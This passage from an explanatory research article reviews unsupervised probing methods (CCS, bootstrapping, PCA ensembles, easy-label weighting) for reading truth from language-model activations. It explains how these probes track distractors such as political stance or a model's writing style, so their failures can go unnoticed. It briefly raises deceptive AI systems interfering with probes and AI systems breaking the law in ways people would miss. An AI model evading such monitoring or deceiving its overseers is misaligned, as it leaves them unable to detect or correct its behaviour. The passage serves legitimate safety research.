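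Another difference in the data could have made the task easier than it looks. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could get some answers right by recognising that model's style.

### Questions with no right answer

Real collections of questions will include some that the model cannot answer, or that have no answer. A useful method should give these scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and scored them with the 70-billion-parameter model. They measured relative confidence:

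relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(politics) + ¼ (difference between the two averages)²]

Suppose correct and incorrect solutions score 2 and −2, and the political opinions score 1 and −1. The variances are 4 and 1 and both averages are zero, so relative confidence is 2 / 2.5 = 80%. If the opinions also score 2 and −2, relative confidence falls to 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. When the two averages are equal, 60% means the maths scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones. CCS separated maths from politics instead of right from wrong. Bootstrapping marked the politically liberal answers as correct, and its scores did not indicate that these questions differ in kind from arithmetic.

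### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first assumes that even if the most salient feature is the wrong one, truth may be among the next few. They combined the scores of many probes, using either random directions or the first 128 or 256 principal components. In the unsupervised version, they added probes to the ensemble one at a time, reversing a probe's sign if it disagreed with the ensemble on more than half of the examples.

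The second remedy adds labelled easy questions, again the number comparisons. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. Another weights each member of an ensemble by its AUROC on the easy questions. With the researchers' settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The remedy would solve the problem if truth looked the same in both datasets and the distractor were unrelated to the easy labels.

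The PCA ensembles avoided the political distractor on LIAR but failed on Civil Comments, and none of the combinations worked reliably across the tests. Rescaling the probes to equal variance, to stop the most variable directions from dominating, lowered accuracy on the sycophancy prompts. An ensemble can include the truth direction and still give it too little weight, and agreement among probes does not help if most of them respond to the same distractor.

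Easy labels also help only if the direction learned from them transfers to other tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes trained on the simplest arithmetic transferred well to recalling facts (an average AUROC of 0.96 at one layer), while those trained on somewhat harder arithmetic transferred weakly. Instructions to judge whether a statement is correct improved the transfer in some cases but did not fix it on the hardest tasks, where the activations for true and false statements overlapped.

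### Limits, and failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or more elaborate kinds of consistency than those in CCS and bootstrapping. They concede that mixing arithmetic with political opinions is unrealistic, and that the contrast led some methods to sort examples by dataset. They suggest that a rough first classifier could help rebalance a training set, though a distractor could mislead that classifier too. None of their models had a motive to interfere with the probes, as a deceptive system might. The models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger ones.

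Unsupervised methods are most useful where no labels exist, such as in detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. The researchers' main warning is that a developer might check a method on GSM8K, see good accuracy and apply it to such a task, where it could detect a salient distractor instead of knowledge. The error would go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. They therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets built to contain the difficulties of the intended use.

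*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related problem with easy-to-hard training. Researchers can avoid checking the hard tasks only if they can predict how training on the easy ones will generalise, but confirming that prediction directly requires evaluating the hard tasks.

In the comments on Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that passes the current benchmarks. A reply argued that a technique that solved 90% of the problem, including on stress tests built by other people, would be valuable wherever a 90% solution helps, which suggests a more modest standard. None of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested came close to that standard.
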